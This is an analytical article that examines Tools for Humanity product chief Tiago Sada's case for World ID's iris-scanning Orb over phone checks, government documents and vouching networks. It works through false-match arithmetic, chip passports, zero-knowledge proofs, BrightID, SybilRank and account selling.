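# Tiago Sada's case for World ID against other ways of proving personhood

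## World ID, Tiago Sada and the choice of iris scans

World ID is a digital credential that lets people show a website or app that an account belongs to a real human who has not enrolled before. Its strongest form comes from the Orb, a camera device that scans a person's face and irises. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, develops World ID as part of a project called World, formerly Worldcoin. Researchers use the term "proof of personhood" for evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. World calls it "proof of human".

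Tiago Sada is the company's chief product officer. In a November 2025 interview with theCUBE, a technology video channel, he said he came to the United States from Mexico to study robotics engineering and left halfway through to start a financial technology company in Latin America. He took that company through the start-up programme Y Combinator, where he met Altman in 2017, and after selling the company he joined the project that Altman and Alex Blania were starting. In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), Sada describes World ID as working more like a replacement for CAPTCHAs (the puzzles sites use to tell people from software) than like a traditional identity system.

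Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many accounts that pass as different people, are older than AI agents. The computer scientist John Douceur, who introduced the idea, showed that a distributed system cannot in general stop them without a logically centralized authority, according to *Identity Amortization* (2026), a study of what fake identities cost. So somebody has to keep a list of who has already enrolled. World spreads its list over several organisations, but logically it is still one list.

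### Present, unique, approving

Concert tickets are one of Sada's favourite cases. He told theCUBE that scalpers' bots take them all and fans then pay five or ten times the price. A box office could prevent repeat purchases by stamping each buyer's hand and selling only to people without a stamp. A warm hand would show that a human is present, and the missing stamp would show that this person had not bought before. Neither would show whether the buyer agreed to this seat at this price.

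A live video call can establish that a person is present, but not that they are unique, because the same person can make twenty calls. A credential from last year's iris scan can establish that its original holder enrolled once, but somebody else, or a piece of software, may be using the phone today. Proving that a person approved an action requires a fresh check at the moment of the action. Tawanda Mahere, director of product at World ID, gave an example in *How World ID Is Redefining Internet Identity*, a podcast by the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital. An AI agent may book flights below $1,000 by itself, but above that sum it must get its owner's approval, and the airline wants to know that the right human gave it.

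*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), an outside analysis of biometric enrollment, distinguishes World's two designs for that fresh check. One compares faces on the phone. The other, still a draft, sends images to a sealed computing environment in the cloud and ties the result to the credential and the current request. Both add to the Orb scan, which alone supports only the claims that the person was present on the day of enrollment and is unique.

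### From the scan to the app

1. The Orb photographs the face and eyes. Thermal, infrared and 3D sensors help it test liveness, meaning that a living person, not a picture, mask or synthetic video, is in front of it. Sada puts the whole visit at about 30 seconds.
2. Software inside the Orb turns the iris images into an iris code, a string of numbers that describes the pattern of the iris.
3. The Orb keeps the images only in encrypted temporary memory, sends an encrypted copy to the person's phone and deletes its own, Tools for Humanity states.
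4. Several outside organisations compare the new iris code with every code enrolled so far. They do this by multi-party computation, a joint calculation in which no party sees the whole of the data.
5. If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID, which lives on the phone.
6. When an app asks for proof, the phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is roughly "my credential is on the list", and the app does not learn which credential it is.
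7. The app also receives a service-specific pseudonym, an identifier that is fixed for one person within one service and that nobody can match to that person's identifiers elsewhere.

Like the hand stamp, the pseudonym lets a service recognize someone who has already used it. In the usual construction, the phone stores a secret number and runs it through a one-way function together with the name of the service. The same secret and service always give the same output, so a ticket seller can notice a second purchase. A dating app gets an unrelated output, which it cannot match with the ticket seller's. Version 4.0 of the protocol, which World presented in April 2026, adds single-use tags to prevent correlation across sites, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

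In its simplest form, multi-party computation splits a number into random pieces that add up to it, so 7 might become 52, −61 and 16. No single piece reveals the number, but the holders can calculate with their pieces and combine only the final answer. In the system that World launched in June 2025, that answer is either "match" or "no match". The blockchain firm Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley operate the system, and neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs a node, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The security firm Least Authority had audited an earlier version in November 2024, after World went from two nodes to three.

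Sada told theCUBE that the Orb can tell whether someone is human "without keeping any of your data", and that afterwards "only you have control of your data". The first statement fits the company's account of the device, but the second is too strong for the system as a whole. Checking for duplicates requires stored data to compare against, so node operators keep fragments of every holder's iris code. Tools for Humanity itself describes protecting these fragments for all Orb-verified holders. They may well be useless to any one operator, but the holder does not control them.

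### What rests on the Orb

All the cryptography comes after the scan. The joint calculation can show that an iris code resembles no earlier code, and the zero-knowledge proof can show that a credential is on the list, but both would also work on a code that a tampered device had made up. World ID therefore relies on trust that the Orb scanned a living person, took the code from that person's eyes and deleted the images. An attacker who got hold of an Orb's signing key could, in principle, enroll people who do not exist.

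The company's defences are a dedicated chip that signs the Orb's output, and the publication of much of the hardware design and software. Publication lets outsiders look for flaws in the design, but it cannot show that a particular Orb is running the published code. In *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, the cryptographer Matthew Green says only that the Orb "purports to contain tamper-resistant hardware".

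In Green's account, a human operator also stands beside the device. But Sada said on the Pantera Capital podcast that all new Orbs are "self-serve", like a cash machine in a coffee shop, with no trained employee next to them. This makes it much cheaper to put Orbs everywhere, but it also removes a person who might notice a strange contact lens or a device with its back off. The enrollment protocol that Wang and colleagues propose has staff supervise liveness checks and limit the number of attempts by default.

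People must still trust the operators of the joint calculation, because its published security argument assumes that they follow the protocol and that a majority of them do not pool their pieces. Wang and colleagues also warn that one person could open two enrollment sessions at the same time, and each session could check the list before the other adds its entry. Both would correctly return "unique", and the person would get two credentials. They reproduced this race on a model of a system other than World's. They did not audit the live World ID service, and the sources they inspected do not establish whether a verdict still holds when the new entry is added, so whether World ID has this flaw is still a question for World to answer.

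Sada says that such a system "ideally" works so that "you don't have to trust anyone". World ID considerably reduces what users have to trust, but they still have to trust the Orb.

### Why face unlock cannot count people

Mahere, not Sada, explained on the Pantera Capital podcast why another biometric scanner was needed when most people already carry one. Apple's Face ID checks whether the face in front of the phone is the one enrolled on that phone. One person with a thousand phones can correctly pass the check on all of them, and an app registers a thousand verified devices.

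The phone does one-to-one matching, comparing a scan with a single stored template. A uniqueness check needs one-to-many matching, which compares a scan with every template enrolled so far. Pooling the phones' templates would not solve the problem, because false matches accumulate as the number of comparisons grows. At an illustrative false-match rate of one in a million, two different people look the same to the system once in a million comparisons. That rate works well for a phone, since a thief has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in. But a uniqueness check might have to search 18 million templates, about the number of people Sada said in April 2026 had verified with an Orb. Multiplying that number by the false-match rate gives an expected 18 false matches for every honest newcomer. If the errors are independent, only about one newcomer in 66 million would get through without a false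 match.

With 8 billion people enrolled, the same rate of 1 in a million would give each newcomer an average of 8,000 false matches. Reducing that average to one requires a rate of 1 in 8 billion, and about 63% of newcomers would still have at least one false match. To turn away no more than 1% of honest newcomers, the system needs a rate of about 1 in 800 billion.

| False-match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per newcomer, 18 million enrolled | Same, 8 billion enrolled |
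|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 18 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1 in 200 billion | 0.00009 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 800 billion | 0.00002 | 0.01 |

Irises come close to this. The Cambridge technical report *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) compared every possible pair among 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East, and put the false-match rate below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. At that rate, fewer than one in 11,000 newcomers would be mistaken for someone already enrolled at World's present size. With 8 billion people enrolled, up to one in 25 could be, though this is a ceiling and the true rate may be far lower. If a system calls someone a duplicate only when both irises match, and the errors are independent, even a false-match rate of one in a million per eye becomes one in a trillion. The images came from different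 cameras and software than the Orb's, so the result supports the choice of the iris more than it supports the Orb.

World has published a speed for the joint calculation of 50 million comparisons a second, Biometric Update reported. At one comparison per enrolled person, checking a newcomer today takes about a third of a second. Enrolling all 8 billion people would take some 32 billion billion comparisons, or about 20,000 years at that speed. But each node runs on only eight Nvidia H100 chips, and if speed grows in proportion to the hardware, around 16,000 chips per node would finish the job in a decade.

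False matches shut out honest people, but Sybil attackers want the opposite error, in which a scan fails to match their own earlier one. A World Bank primer on biometrics explains that a stricter standard for declaring a match reduces the first error but increases the second. Under the two-eye rule, for example, a cheat needs to spoil the scan of only one eye. The Cambridge comparisons were all between different eyes, so they don't measure how often two scans of the same eye fail to match. Wang and colleagues found that people who deliberately changed their appearance got past a face-based duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. An iris is harder to disguise than a face, but the equivalent rate for Orb scans would measure vulnerability to Sybil attacks more directly than any false-match rate.

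### The argument by elimination

Sada's own case for biometrics starts from the alternatives rather than from error rates. When theCUBE asked how the company ended up with the Orb, and whether it had tried passports, he said that nobody wakes up wanting to build a hardware device and spread it over the world, and that the company had tried everything else it could think of. He then went through the alternatives in order.

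Sada began with email, phone verification and CAPTCHAs, which he said "just don't work anymore" because AI easily gets past them. He then gave three reasons against government documents: more than half of the world's population has no ID that a company can verify digitally; checking one exposes a name, a picture, a date of birth and often an address; and, most important to him, a forger with generative AI can fake both the card and the face. The company next considered "mathematical models where people endorse each other", but he gave no reason against them. He then stated his conclusion, which he said governments and companies like Apple had reached long before: "the fundamental answer is biometrics. Fundamentally, you have to verify that someone is there."

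An argument by elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete, each rejection is justified, and the remaining option passes the tests that the others failed.

The list omits at least one proof-of-personhood method that *Identity Amortization* mentions, pseudonym parties, which bind identities to people who are physically present. In the classic version, everyone gathers at the same hour and each person leaves with one token, since nobody can be in two places at once. This verifies that someone is there without storing anything about their body. Such parties may be hopeless to organise for billions of people, but Sada does not consider them in his answer. He also does not consider combinations, such as a document check backed by endorsements, where each method might make up for the other's weakness.

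The appeal to Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple uses biometrics for one-to-one matching and "someone is there" is a claim about presence. Neither establishes uniqueness, which separates World ID from a phone and which Mahere stressed when comparing the two. Even if biometrics are the best approach, the case for using the iris comes from the company's white paper and the arithmetic above. In 2023, Biometric Update also called the iris the best choice then available for billions of users at a very low false-match rate. The white paper adds that smartphone cameras resolve the iris too poorly, which is why World ID uses the Orb.

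The Orb should be judged by the same criteria Sada used to reject documents. He objected to their limited reach, but an Orb reaches only people who can get to one. He also objected on privacy grounds, where World ID protects users well from apps but less completely from the operators who hold the fragments. His main objection was that AI can forge what the camera sees. The Orb is also a camera, though its better sensors and signing chip should make it much harder to fool than a phone pointed at a document. Ruling out the alternatives doesn't establish how much harder, but having attackers test an Orb could help.

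## Phone checks and government documents

Sada dismissed email addresses, phone numbers and CAPTCHAs because AI easily gets past them. World gives a better reason in its white paper, a chapter of which appears in WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* ("PoP" is proof of personhood). One person can have several email addresses and phone numbers, pass them on to somebody else, and solve any number of CAPTCHAs, all without AI. Even a CAPTCHA that no software could solve would show only that a person was present, not that they had signed up just once.

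A phone number at least costs money, so a site that requires one puts a price on each account. Andy Wang, head of network at Tools for Humanity, explained on the Pantera Capital podcast why a price is a poor filter. A scalper who can resell a restaurant reservation may gladly pay $10 for it, while someone who only wants dinner will not. Likewise, if a $100 concert ticket resells for $500, the scalper makes $400, so even a $50 phone number would be worth buying. Raising the price would drive away honest fans long before it stopped the scalper.

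### Who has an ID that a computer can check

Sada's first argument against documents is that more than half of the world's population has no ID that a company can verify digitally. The white paper gives the same figure, citing a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. According to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, about 850 million people had no official ID in 2021 (11% of a world population of 8 billion), at least 1.25 billion had no digitally verifiable identity (16%), and at least 3.3 billion had no access to a government digital identity for online transactions (41%).

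The 16% category is closest to Sada's wording. Even the widest category covers less than half of the world's population, and it is shrinking. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* puts it at 2.9 billion people, or 36%, in 2024. Adding the 850 million to the 3.3 billion would take the 2021 total just past half, but would double-count everyone who lacked both.

However, Sada is right by a wide margin if the question is how many people own an ID that works online. In the surveyed countries that offer one, 32% of adults told the World Bank they had it, and 23% had used it. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) counts 1.8 billion adults whose country offers none. If the 32% rate held in every other country, about 1.3 billion of the world's roughly 6 billion adults would own an online ID, and more than three-quarters would not. This is a rough extrapolation,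 since ownership ranges from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey.

A government without an online ID has to build one, which can take years. If an ID already exists but people ignore it, they may sign up as soon as a ticket seller or dating app gives them a reason to. People also need a reason to visit World's Orb.

### What a document check reveals

Sada's second argument is that to verify an ID, "you have to see everything about a person". This is true when a site asks for a photo of a passport or driver's license, and collections of these photos leak. Unchained, a crypto news site, cites a report by the security journalist Brian Krebs that a dark-web service is selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licenses, apparently from a breached verification company.

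A phone can check a modern passport by reading its chip over short-range radio. The chip holds the owner's details and photo as files. The state calculates a short digital fingerprint of each file and signs the list with a secret key. The phone recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature against the country's public key. If someone has changed even one letter of the name, that file's fingerprint will not match the signed one.

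The phone can then keep all of this data private and send only a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "a recognized state signed my document, and the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago". To catch people who register twice, the phone also derives a pseudonym from the document's data instead of from a stored secret number. The open-source project Proof of Passport uses passports in this way to defend against Sybil attacks, according to its Ecosyste.ms directory entry, *Proof of Passport*.

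World accepts in its white paper that zero-knowledge proofs from chip documents can solve the privacy problem, and names their low prevalence as the main drawback. By June 2025 the company was offering such proofs itself, as Biometric Update's *World positions World App as a ZKP-based age verification solution* reported. Five months later, Sada told theCUBE that a check has to see everything. He was explaining how the company had arrived at the Orb, so he may have been thinking of document checks from several years earlier, but he used the present tense.

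In September 2026 World open-sourced ProveKit, the software behind its document proofs. World told The Block (2026) that ProveKit can prove age, nationality or possession of a valid ID, and that the site receives only the confirmation. The Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones* contrasts this with uploading a passport and trusting another company to store it. *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (Stapelberg, 2025) had announced the release of Google's own libraries fourteen months earlier, so private document checks do not depend on World.

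Sada's second premise is therefore false as a general claim about documents. A narrower version may be true, because the state that issued a passport also has the data on its chip. If the pseudonym depends on that data alone, the state can calculate it for every citizen and identify who owns each account. A thief with a stolen passport database could do the same. Mixing in a secret that only the user knows would prevent this, but the user could then choose a new secret and register again. A better design would split a secret key among several organisations and have them calculate the pseudonym jointly, much as World's partners compare iris codes. People would then have to trust those organisations not to collude.

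World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026) still maintains that government IDs "create surveillance risks". This is plainly right about photo uploads, but whether it is right about chip proofs depends on who can recalculate the pseudonym.

Hiding the data also doesn't help people who have no document. Barnett (2026) discusses this problem in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By August 2026, when the piece came out, about half of US states had some online age-verification law. If private proofs make it easy for sites to demand an ID, more sites may do so, and each site that does excludes people who don't have one.

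### Forged cards and signed chips

Sada's main objection is that IDs can be forged, a concern that goes back to his time running a financial technology company. He told theCUBE that even then, a picture of an ID from Google Images, printed and held up on cardboard, would get past most identity-check providers, and that generative AI has made the fakes much better.

But an image generator cannot produce a state's signature. To fake a chip, a forger needs the country's signing key, a corrupt official with access to it, or genuine data from somebody else's chip. Genuine data is probably the easiest to get. A copy carries the same valid signature as the original, so anyone who has once read the chip could keep the data and make proofs from it. Some passports guard against this with a separate secret key that never leaves the chip. A verifier can send the chip a fresh challenge, which cannot be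 answered without that key.

Even the original chip doesn't show who is holding it. An app can compare a live face with the signed photo, but the deepfakes that worry Sada could fool that check. The chip therefore addresses only the part of his objection that concerns the card. World ID has a related weakness after enrollment, since the phone that holds the credential can change hands.

A passport chip also can't show whether its holder has already registered with a different document. In its white paper World separates the question "is this person who they claim to be?" from "has this person registered before?", and states designed passports to answer the first. A dual national has two genuine passports, and many people have both a passport and a national ID card. A service could try to link a person's documents by name and birth date, but different people can share both. If 10,000 people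 in a country share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, they form about 50 million pairs. With some 25,600 possible dates, nearly 2,000 of those pairs would also share a birth date. Anyone who changed their name on marrying would look like a new person. Using the document number instead avoids these mix-ups, but a renewed passport has a new number, so a banned scalper could register again after every renewal.

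Duplicate documents are a smaller problem than duplicate phone numbers. An honest state gives each person perhaps two or three documents, and nobody collects a thousand that way. That would be tolerable for a concert with a limit of four tickets per person, but not for a vote or a universal payment. A dishonest state is a much bigger problem, because whoever controls the signing key can invent as many citizens as they like. A stolen Orb key would allow the same fraud. A service can refuse all passports from a dishonest state, but then it also refuses the real people who live there.

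### From one Orb to three kinds of proof

In a July 2023 interview, Sada said Worldcoin used the Orb instead of "know your customer" checks, which financial firms must run on their clients, partly because it was "the most private thing we could come up with" (Abrams, 2023, *Worldcoin's Head of Product*). This was a fair claim if the Orb is compared with uploading a passport photo.

The company later added credentials from chip passports and national IDs. It described them to the research firm Forrester as a lower-assurance defence against Sybil attacks that doesn't require a visit to an Orb. According to Axios, by April 2026 people could verify themselves with a selfie, a government ID or an Orb scan, and each company using World ID chose the level it required. Sada called the Orb the "gold standard" on the Pantera Capital podcast and said the new Selfie Check gave "a light assurance" that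 an account belonged to a human. He hoped people would start with Selfie Check and "graduate" to the Orb.

World offered three proofs in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Proof of Presence relies on a quick phone check. Proof of Attributes confirms details such as age or nationality from government credentials without disclosing identity. Proof of Human shows that someone is a unique person and still requires an Orb.

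The new names are clearer than the April tiers because they separate claims that the tiers had put on one scale. They also give documents a smaller role. In April a government ID was a middling way to show that someone was human, whereas in October it was used to show facts about them and the Orb was used to establish uniqueness. World has conceded the second premise in its products, since Proof of Attributes checks a document without revealing it. World still ranks documents below the Orb, but it now has to justify that ranking by reach and duplicates more than by privacy.

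World's own reasoning counts more heavily against the selfie check. In *Private Proof of Human*, the company warns that without uniqueness, AI agents could hire "human farms", something like call centres, whose workers supply a human presence around the clock. Proof of Presence may stop an unattended bot, but by this argument it cannot stop a farm, because a worker who passes selfie checks all day is a real person every time. In April 2026, a little over half of World's nearly 40 million users had not been verified by an Orb.

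### How many people each method reaches

Sada's first premise is about reach, so it is fair to compare the 18 million people the Orb has verified with the number who hold government documents. ABI Research's *ePassport and Legacy Passport Installed Base* (2023) counts 1.04 billion chip passports in circulation, 87% of all passports. *ePassport Basics*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, lists more than 140 issuers.

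| | People | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Verified with an Orb, April 2026 | 18 million | 0.2% |
| Chip passports in circulation, 2023 | 1.04 billion | 13% |
| Living where the state offers an online digital ID, 2024 | about 5.1 billion | 64% |
| Holding official ID of any kind, 2024 | about 7.2 billion | 90% |

National ID cards with chips add to the second row. The World Bank found that at least 100 countries issue them, though many holders will also have a passport. About seven people in eight have no passport, so Sada's premise is true if only passports are counted. But passports are also the documents that best answer his other two objections. Photographed documents cover far more people, but they expose personal data and AI can forge them, so no single kind of document fails all three of his tests badly.

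Even chip passports outnumber the people verified by the Orb by nearly 60 to one. ABI Research expected about 200 million chip passports to ship each year through 2027. At that rate, in five weeks passport offices issue about as many passports as World has verified people in its history, though many of those passports are renewals. World reported 12 million verified people shortly before its US launch in May 2025, so it added about 6 million in the following year. At that pace, it would need about 170 years to match the number of existing passports. Sada told theCUBE in November 2025 that the number of verified people was "getting close to 20 million", so either he rounded up a lot or growth was slow over the winter.

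A straight-line projection may underestimate the growth of a young network. Sada said that between a quarter and a third of people in Lisbon, Kuala Lumpur and Buenos Aires have verified. The Orb is also fast enough to reach everyone. At 30 seconds a visit, an Orb that ran for 12 hours a day could scan about 525,000 people a year, so around 1,500 Orbs could in theory scan 8 billion people in a decade. If the Orbs were idle for 99% of those hours, it would take about 150,000. Abrams says each one costs a few thousand dollars to make, so 150,000 would probably cost less than a billion dollars.

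Getting people to visit an Orb is harder than getting them to use their phones. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* points out that most identity checks use sensors already in the phone, and that customers have seldom been willing to pay for extra ones. People can scan a passport at home, but using an Orb requires a trip and perhaps a long queue. Several countries have investigated or banned the project. Crypto exchanges must check a customer's documents even if the customer has a World ID. Forrester also objects that ordinary phones can already run liveness checks, which is true, but those checks don't show whether someone has already registered.

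Sada's answer is to bring Orbs closer to people and make joining easier. Self-serve Orbs need no lease, local businesses can rent Orbs and earn a small fee per verification, and Selfie Check lets people join before they visit an Orb. He told Axios that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of an Orb, and that a service that brings Orbs to people on demand would launch in San Francisco after a pilot in Argentina.

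This may well increase adoption, but it does little to support the first premise, because most people in those cities already have documents. The World Bank found that among adults without ID in low-income countries, 46% blamed the paperwork, 44% the distance to a registration point and 40% the cost. World ID is free and requires no birth certificate, which is an advantage over a passport office, but people must still travel far to register until somebody puts an Orb nearby. World ID is also stored on a phone, and about 41% of adults without an ID told the World Bank that they cannot buy a SIM card.

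## Networks in which people vouch for one another

Sada has said very little in public about vouching networks, also called webs of trust, which infer who is a unique person from users' endorsements of one another. He mentioned them briefly in his interview with theCUBE but didn't name a system or say why his company dropped the idea. The company and its chief executive, Alex Blania, have made a fuller case against vouching.

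World's white paper, which WorldDAO reproduces, distinguishes two designs. In one, people check each other's faces or documents. World objects that they make mistakes and that deepfakes can fool them. Requiring a deposit for each endorsement would make people more careful but also reluctant to endorse anyone, and it would exclude those without spare money. In the other design, software infers who is real from the pattern of relationships. World objects that these relationships are slow to build worldwide and that AI will soon fake them at scale, perhaps with human help. It concludes that such a system must accept that some people will hold several accounts.

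Blania said more bluntly in Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet* that "the only way to solve this problem fundamentally is to use biometrics". According to a summary of another interview, StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network*, webs of trust will become obsolete "within months" as AI agents outdo people at persuasion and impersonation. But he said in Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025) that the company would build any proof of human it believed would work. His objection to vouching is therefore practical, and can be tested by looking at a network that tried it.

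### BrightID and Aura

BrightID, which launched in January 2019, is one of the networks World names in its white paper. BrightID's *Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2020) describes the original design. Two people who know each other open the app, one scans a code on the other's screen, and both sign a record of the connection. Only they see each other's name and photo. Independent computers keep copies of the resulting graph, in which accounts are points and connections are lines.

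Software then analyses the graph, starting from "seeds", which are people or groups the network already trusts. Each user also picks a primary group, such as close family. More than half of the group's members must agree to the choice, and any member can veto it. The user receives whatever verification the group has. Someone who wanted a second account would need a second group to accept them as a member.

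Most BrightID users turned out not to want to vouch for others. They only wanted to be verified so that they could use some app, BrightID's founder, Adam Stallard, wrote in its reply to a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Many were verified by joining a video call with a host. Stallard considers this a stopgap because he thinks verification should come from people who already know you.

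Aura, a later layer on top of BrightID, gives the work to volunteer experts. According to BrightID's *Managers*, "players" verify people they know, "trainers" evaluate players, and "managers" evaluate trainers and one another. A player may ask a newcomer to connect with more of their acquaintances, in case one of them has already helped the same person verify a different account. Managers can cut off a whole region of the graph if they suspect an attack. The graph analysis covers only managers' connections. If 1% of users join Aura and 1% of those become managers, as in Stallard's example, the analysis covers only about a million people in a network of 10 billion, but those managers, one user in 10,000, oversee everyone else.

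BrightID has stayed small. Optimism's *BrightID*, the project's entry on a funding ballot, lists 110,000 unique users, 16 apps and about $760,000 in funding. The Orb has verified around 160 times as many people. In July 2025, Web3ClassDAO's *BrightID* still put the total at just over 100,000 and said the video sessions were not held regularly. According to *BrightID Stamp (Retired)*, Human Passport, a service that scores how likely a crypto account is to belong to a unique person, stopped counting BrightID verifications in January 2026. BrightID has not shut down, though, and in August 2026 Aura's *Prove you're human. Not who you are* still invited people to download the app and get verified.

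Stallard says BrightID is as ambitious as World, "just much less funded", and $7 per user is very little. BrightID's size therefore doesn't show that vouching cannot grow. But he also says BrightID's main challenge is that new users must already know somebody in the network, which is close to World's objection that relationships are slow to build.

### How many fakes get in

BrightID based part of its research on SybilRank, an algorithm that Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues presented in 2012 in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and connect them to each other so that each one looks popular. Getting real people to connect with them is harder, so few connections link the fake accounts to real ones. SybilRank looks for this bottleneck.

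The operator first checks a few accounts by hand and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its connections. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, before much trust has passed through the bottleneck. It then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of connections, so that popular accounts don't rank high just for being popular.

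Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real accounts and four fakes, starting with all the trust on two of the real ones. After four rounds, every real account has more trust per connection than any fake. After more than 50 rounds, the difference has disappeared, so the algorithm has to stop early.

They proved that the number of fakes ranking above real users grows at most in proportion to

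g × log n

where g is the number of links between fake and real accounts and n is the number of accounts in the network. Suppose an attacker gets 100 such links in a network of a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so on the order of 100 × 20 = 2,000 fakes could pass. This ignores a constant that could make the true figure several times larger or smaller.

The attacker gains nothing by creating more fakes, because the formula doesn't include their total number. Growth of the network also makes little difference. With 8 billion accounts, the logarithm is about 33, so the same 100 links would let in some 3,300 fakes. But the number of fakes let in rises in proportion to the number of links.

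Even if only 0.2% of a million accounts are fake, one scalper could own all 2,000 of them. At four tickets each, the scalper could buy 8,000 tickets, or 40% of a 20,000-seat arena. If the scalper paid real users $30 for each link, a fake would cost about $1.50. World is right that a vouching network gives up strict uniqueness, but the number of links limits the damage, whereas someone with a stolen Orb signing key could enroll any number of people who do not exist.

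In these terms, Blania's argument about AI is that g will become very large. Cao and colleagues assume that easily made fake accounts struggle to befriend real people, and a chatbot that can keep up thousands of friendships would undermine that assumption. This is a serious problem for any network that accepts online friendships, and BrightID's video calls are vulnerable to deepfakes. But if two people have to meet in the same room to connect, an AI still needs a human accomplice at each meeting. AI could help recruit accomplices, but they would still have to be paid.

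### Newcomers who know nobody

The proof also assumes that the attacker links to real users at random and that real users are well connected, so that trust starting anywhere among them soon reaches the rest. In simulations, attackers who befriended people close to a seed did better. Real users can also form communities with few links between them, and a community without a seed may look much like a cluster of fakes.

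Cao and colleagues faced this problem when they ran SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. They placed seeds in each community they detected. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. By comparison, about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports were fake. Further up the list, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. No cut-off cleanly separated real users from fakes, so Tuenti still needed people to check accounts.

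BrightID doesn't have staff to inspect every doubtful account, so it has to choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off admits fewer fakes but rejects more real people who have few connections. BrightID proposed planting simulated fakes in the graph to see where they ranked.

New users are the hardest case. SybilRank mistook new Tuenti users for fakes because they had few connections, so Cao and colleagues left very recent accounts out of the ranking. A social network can wait while people make friends, but a system that people join to prove they are human can't easily do the same, because every applicant is new.

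BrightID's remedy is to create new seed groups for poorly connected regions. An existing seed group takes responsibility for each new one, and auditors who know people in the region check whether real users there are becoming easier to verify. If not, the existing group can withdraw the new group's status. This could work, but somebody already in the network must know whom to trust in the new region, and a dishonest seed group could verify its own fakes until the auditors noticed.

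### Buterin's comparison

The best-known comparison of vouching and biometrics is the essay Stallard was answering, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023). Buterin rated three approaches: vouching, biometrics on ordinary devices (systems such as Proof of Humanity, in which people upload a video of their face), and biometrics on special hardware (the Orb).

| | Privacy | Ease of reaching everyone | Decentralization | Resistance to fake people |
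|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
| Biometrics on ordinary devices | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

Vouching needs no special hardware and collects no biometric data. Nobody has to trust a single manufacturer, or keep improving a scanner as forgers improve their fakes. Vouching can also give people a score instead of a yes or no, so a mistake is less likely to shut someone out completely. Buterin largely agreed with these points.

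He then raised four objections. People can join only if they know a member, which could exclude whole regions. The graph may reveal who knows whom, which is hard to hide when software has to analyse the whole graph. Wealthy, well-connected people could use their contacts to get several accounts. Finally, most people are too lazy to report who is real, so the network may come to depend on central authorities. Stallard's experience with BrightID's users supports the point about laziness, although BrightID turned to volunteer experts rather than governments.

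The privacy score is low even though Aura promises to share nothing new about its users. Stallard himself says he would never call BrightID anonymous. Somebody who seized a user's phone could see that user's connections. People might be judged by those connections, and a list of friends could be more dangerous to a dissident than an iris code.

Buterin raised equally substantial objections to the Orb. He warned that a manufacturer could build in a back door and create unlimited fake people, and that it would be hard to put an Orb within reach of everyone. He also worried that anyone who scanned your eyes could look you up in the database of iris codes. He suggested keeping the codes inside a multi-party computation for more privacy. World has since done this, so the Orb's privacy score might be higher today.

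Buterin recommended combining vouching with biometrics. He argued that a vouching network that starts from a few hundred friends of its founders will miss much of the world, but one that starts from tens of millions of people with biometric IDs "could actually work". With 18 million Orb verifications, World is now near that scale. Stallard asked why Buterin would start with Worldcoin rather than chip passports, a fair question given that over a billion of them exist. Starting with either would put trusted people in far more communities than BrightID reached. World's objections to vouching alone are much weaker against a combined network.

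### Real people who sell or rent their accounts

Iris scans and endorsements are both meant to show that an account belongs to a unique person, but that person may let somebody else use it. In 2023, people enrolling at an Orb held up a code from their phone, and Buterin pointed out that they could hold up a buyer's code instead, giving the buyer control of the World ID. He thought many people would do this for $30 and wrote that such sales seemed to be happening already. Stallard has likewise seen people sell BrightID accounts without knowing what they were selling.

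Buterin talked to the teams behind Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity and reported that neither was seeing many deepfake attacks, because hiring real people was cheap and easy. Sada's main objection to documents is that AI can forge them, but an attacker who can hire people doesn't need to forge anything. A scalper who makes $400 on a ticket could pay someone $30 to buy it and keep $370.

One defence is to let people cancel accounts they have sold. A BrightID user can do this if two trusted contacts approve a new key. Buterin proposed letting World ID holders scan their eyes again to cancel the old credential. Few buyers would pay much for an account that might stop working the next day. But sellers must know that they can cancel, a World ID seller needs an Orb nearby, and a buyer might threaten the seller. Stallard also asked what would happen if a thief with a copy of someone's irises kept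 re-registering in their place.

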